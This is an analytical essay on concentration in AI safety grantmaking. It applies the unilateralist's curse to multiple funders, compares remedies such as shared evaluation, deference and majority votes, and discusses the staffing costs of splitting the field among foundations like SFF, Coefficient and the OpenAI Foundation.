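Bostrom and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which any one person can block a project, so the most pessimistic person decides. Each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council, for example, can veto a resolution. This can also happen inside a single grantmaker. If an officer, a manager and a chief executive must all agree, and each wrongly refuses a good project 20% of the time, the grantmaker rejects about half of the good projects.

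#### Good projects that nobody funds

Having several funders protects good projects from mistaken refusals. If each funder wrongly refuses a good project 40% of the time, two funders deciding independently will both refuse it only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

| Independent funders | Harmful project finds a backer | Good project finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% |
| 5 | 23% | 1% |
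| 15 | 54% | Under 0.01% |

The first few extra funders bring most of the benefit, but the danger from harmful projects keeps growing with each new funder. The best number of funders depends on how common harmful projects are and how much damage they do. If one application in ten is harmful, a second funder is worth having unless a harmful project does more than about 45 times as much damage as a good one does good. That limit falls to about 10 times when going from two funders to five, and to 0.3 times when going from five to fifteen, so the last ten funders make things worse even if harmful projects do fairly little damage.

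These limits assume that every funder has the money for whatever it approves and that new funders judge as well as old ones. The error rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Lewars thinks the curse is manageable because he expects fewer than fifteen large grantmakers, perhaps one for each Anthropic founder plus some existing funds that grow. At these rates, fifteen would be too many unless they consulted one another.

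A single funder can also do harm, even without the unilateralist's curse. The $30 million grant to OpenAI, which critics often cite as harmful, came from a dominant funder. Lewars adds that a lone funder has no peer who might talk it out of a mistake.

#### Where the curse matters

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the theory but argued that institutions often limit the damage. A researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should still pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch the danger. Many research grants are similar, since other researchers will probably criticise a weak theory paper before anyone relies on it.

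Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for small chances of enormous harm, badly regulated areas and new technologies. He put future AI in all three groups but excluded the AI of 2016. That exception looks out of date. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, cited an Anthropic model from 2026 that can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system. Grants most need a second opinion when their effects are hard to reverse, such as when a grant helps to start an AI developer, publishes a dangerous technique or turns a political party against regulation.

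### When funders make the same mistakes

The percentages above assume that funders make their mistakes independently. If five funders always reach the same verdict, a harmful project finds a backer 5% of the time and a good one finds none 40% of the time, the same as with one funder.

Real funders judge projects only partly independently. Suppose five funders follow the same adviser on half of all projects and judge the rest independently. A harmful project then gets funded about 14% of the time, and a good one goes unfunded about 21% of the time. Two fully independent funders would do better on both counts, at 10% and 16%.

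A reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online critique of the theory, illustrated the problem with a guru. If 90% of people take their opinion on a subject from him, they look like a large majority but have contributed only one judgement. If the other 10% follow many different teachers and all think he is wrong, their agreement may be better evidence.

AI safety funders have many ties to one another. Open Philanthropy helped pay Longview's running costs, and people move between SFF's recommenders and Lightcone Commons' evaluators. Lewars concedes that new foundations will add little if they hire from the same pool, and suggests recruiting outside effective altruism.

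But funders' stated aims differ. According to Manifund, Tallinn's priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, while Macroscopic's include AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. A group that wants to design off-switches may get a different answer from Tallinn's recommenders than from Coefficient, even if the people in both places know one another.

### How funders could lift the curse

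Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often.

One option is for funders to share evidence and reasoning before any of them acts. Funders know things about applicants that others do not, but they may have learned them in confidence, and comparing notes takes time. Muehlhauser wrote in May 2026 that he had information that made him pessimistic about some of SFF's recent grantees. A reader replied that it would be very useful if he could tell SFF why Coefficient had not funded particular applicants.

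Funders who share their views too early may lose their independence, because one funder's doubts can influence everyone else's first impression. A commenter on the critique suggested that funders "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Each funder would write down its own assessment before seeing the others' and use all of them to decide.

Another method needs no communication. A funder can consider what being the only one willing to pay would imply about a project's value, and raise its standard accordingly. In one version of the model, projects are worth zero on average, and their values vary as much as people's errors do. Each person should then act only if their estimate is above 0.54 when two people could act, or above 1 when four could. Each must know roughly how many others could act and assume that the others follow the same rule.

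It is hard to judge a project from another grantmaker's refusal. Coefficient may turn down a good group because it has no time to investigate or because the group wants more varied donors. A second funder that treated every such refusal as a warning would leave the same gaps as Coefficient. The second funder needs to know whether Coefficient thought the project harmful, thought it merely not good enough, or never looked at it.

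The third method is to defer to the group's decision while keeping one's own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". The group might follow existing laws and customs or take a majority vote. If members cannot communicate, each could choose to act only if a majority would probably approve. American microbiologists went further in 1974, when they agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different sources until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. A few large funders could likewise agree to pause one kind of grant until they had discussed its safety.

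Requiring a majority vote on every grant would block too many good projects. With five funders and the error rates used above, a majority would back a harmful project only 0.1% of the time, but it would refuse a good one 32% of the time, little better than the 40% for a single funder. To avoid this, SFF lets one enthusiastic recommender support a project.

A better rule would require a funder to get other funders' agreement when they think a project is dangerous, but not when they think it is merely useless. A useless project mostly wastes the funder's own money, while a dangerous one puts everyone at risk. Even so, a vote among funders would leave out nearly everyone the project could harm. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the people affected should also have a vote.

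Lewars writes that none of the remedies in "The Unilateralist's Curse" gives power to a single decision-maker. This is not quite right, since deference can also mean letting one member of the group decide. "The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of a rule that only the tallest person may act, which lifts the curse because it leaves one judge. It rejects this as a practical rule, partly because it gives no protection against that person's errors. By the same reasoning, a single funder avoids the curse but can still make mistakes because of its own blind spots.

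#### The historical objection

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might not be better off if people had always followed their principle. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes of people who acted alone better than their failures, and that the curse may once have helped to offset too much deference. According to the online critique, acting alone does far more good than harm in most fields.

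AI safety funding is an example in the critic's favor. In 2006 most philanthropists and AI experts would have voted against funding the Singularity Institute, but Thiel funded it anyway. Early grants were small and few people noticed them, so a mistake would have done little harm. Funders now give over $1 billion a year, some of it to influence laws and companies, so the freedom to fund what most others would reject carries greater risks.

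### What it would cost to split the work

A second large grantmaker would need experienced staff, and the field has only about 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers. Muehlhauser says Coefficient can hire only so many beginners before it needs more managers to supervise them. If a new foundation recruited a few of Coefficient's managers, Coefficient could train fewer beginners.

Two grantmakers would also duplicate some investigations. If 40 people can each investigate ten projects a year, together they can cover 400. If a third of the projects apply to two funders and both investigate, the same staff can cover only 300. Some of the repeated work is useful, because a second investigation makes the second judgement independent.

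Funders can also pay for the same thing twice. Lewars reports that two grantmakers sometimes give large sums to the same organisation without knowing about each other's grants. Funders can avoid this by talking to each other, which takes more staff time, or by using a shared system such as Lightcone Commons, which divides the cost of a project among the donors who want to fund it.

#### The dispute over part-time recommenders

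In May 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Muehlhauser over SFF's part-time recommenders and Coefficient's shortage of staff. His challenge also bears on whether grantmaking needs so many specialists. He thought five groups could use more money: METR, MATS, the AI testing organisations Apollo and Palisade, and Tarbell, which supports AI journalism. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of them, most within the past year, so the two sides disagreed mainly about how much these groups should get.

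Muehlhauser replied that SFF mostly responds to applications, while his new staff would also have to find founders. He added that many of SFF's recent grantees had already received money from Coefficient.

By a rough calculation, SFF's recommenders distribute more money per hour of work than Coefficient's grantmakers. SFF's twelve recommenders distributed $34.9 million in 2025, or about $97,000 per hour if each worked the 30 hours that SFF asks for. A Coefficient grantmaker who moves $33 million in a 2,000-hour year handles about $16,500 per hour. Some recommenders work several times longer than SFF asks, and the calculation leaves out SFF's own staff, but SFF's hourly figure would still be higher if its recommenders worked three times as long.

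SFF may do well at an easier job, helped by the checks Coefficient has already made on many of the same groups. Alexander considered only that Coefficient could copy SFF or that SFF does harm. SFF's grants can also fall below Coefficient's standard and still be better than leaving Tallinn's money unspent. Splitting the field between two funders would therefore have few drawbacks where grantees are well known and apply on their own. The drawbacks would be much greater in the search for founders, where two teams might spend months courting the same person.

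With several funders, more people could also learn grantmaking. A reader of lukeprog's post proposed that beginners start with very small grants, move on to part-time work like SFF's, and get a full-time job if they choose well. Others think Coefficient already turns away suitable people. If they are right, a second employer with different tastes would add grantmakers to the field, but if Coefficient hires everyone suitable, the new employer would mostly take grantmakers from Coefficient. Outsiders have no data on rejected applicants that would settle this.

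### Which remedies spread money and which spread decisions

Funders and grantees already reduce concentration in several ways. Most of these methods spread either the sources of money or the power to decide who gets it, and few spread both.

| Remedy | Example | Spreads money? | Spreads decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on one funder's share | Groups that take less than half their budget from Good Ventures | Yes, within each group | Only if the other donors judge for themselves |
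| Matching | Tallinn's pledges in 2025 | Yes, if it attracts new donors | Partly, since outside donors determine which pledges he pays |
| Regranting | SFF's speculators, Manifund's regrantors | No | Yes, for as long as the donor allows it |
| Pooled fund | Emerging Challenges Fund, AISTOF | Yes | No, because the fund's staff choose |
| Shared round with many evaluators | Lightcone Commons | Yes | Yes |
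| New foundation | OpenAI Foundation | Yes | Yes, if its staff form their own views |

Caps and matches depend on other donors. A cap makes a group safer if other donors exist, but otherwise leaves it with less money. A match may not spread funding or decisions among more donors if the grantee would have raised the outside money anyway, as FAR.AI probably would have in 2025.

A regrantor can support a project that the donor's staff would have missed, but the whole regranting programme ends if the donor leaves, as the Future Fund's did. A pooled fund can survive the loss of a donor, but a small staff decides how to spend many people's money. In policy work, Coefficient Giving usually advises donors on separate gifts instead of pooling their money, because a policy group's influence depends partly on who visibly supports it.

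A new foundation can spread both, and is the remedy closest to what Lewars wants. The OpenAI Foundation has made funding a little less concentrated, but it has very few grantmakers, and its wealth depends on OpenAI, whose risks some of its grantees study. Lewars advises most donors to build up existing medium-sized grantmakers, and thinks only donors with more than $100 million to give should consider starting their own.

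Moskovitz and Tuna could also create a second funder by making a large, irrevocable gift to an independent organisation. Unlike a regrantor, the organisation could keep making grants if they later changed their minds. Moskovitz's advisers once talked him out of a similar plan because critics would still blame him for its grants. A new donor with a lower public profile might find that easier to accept.
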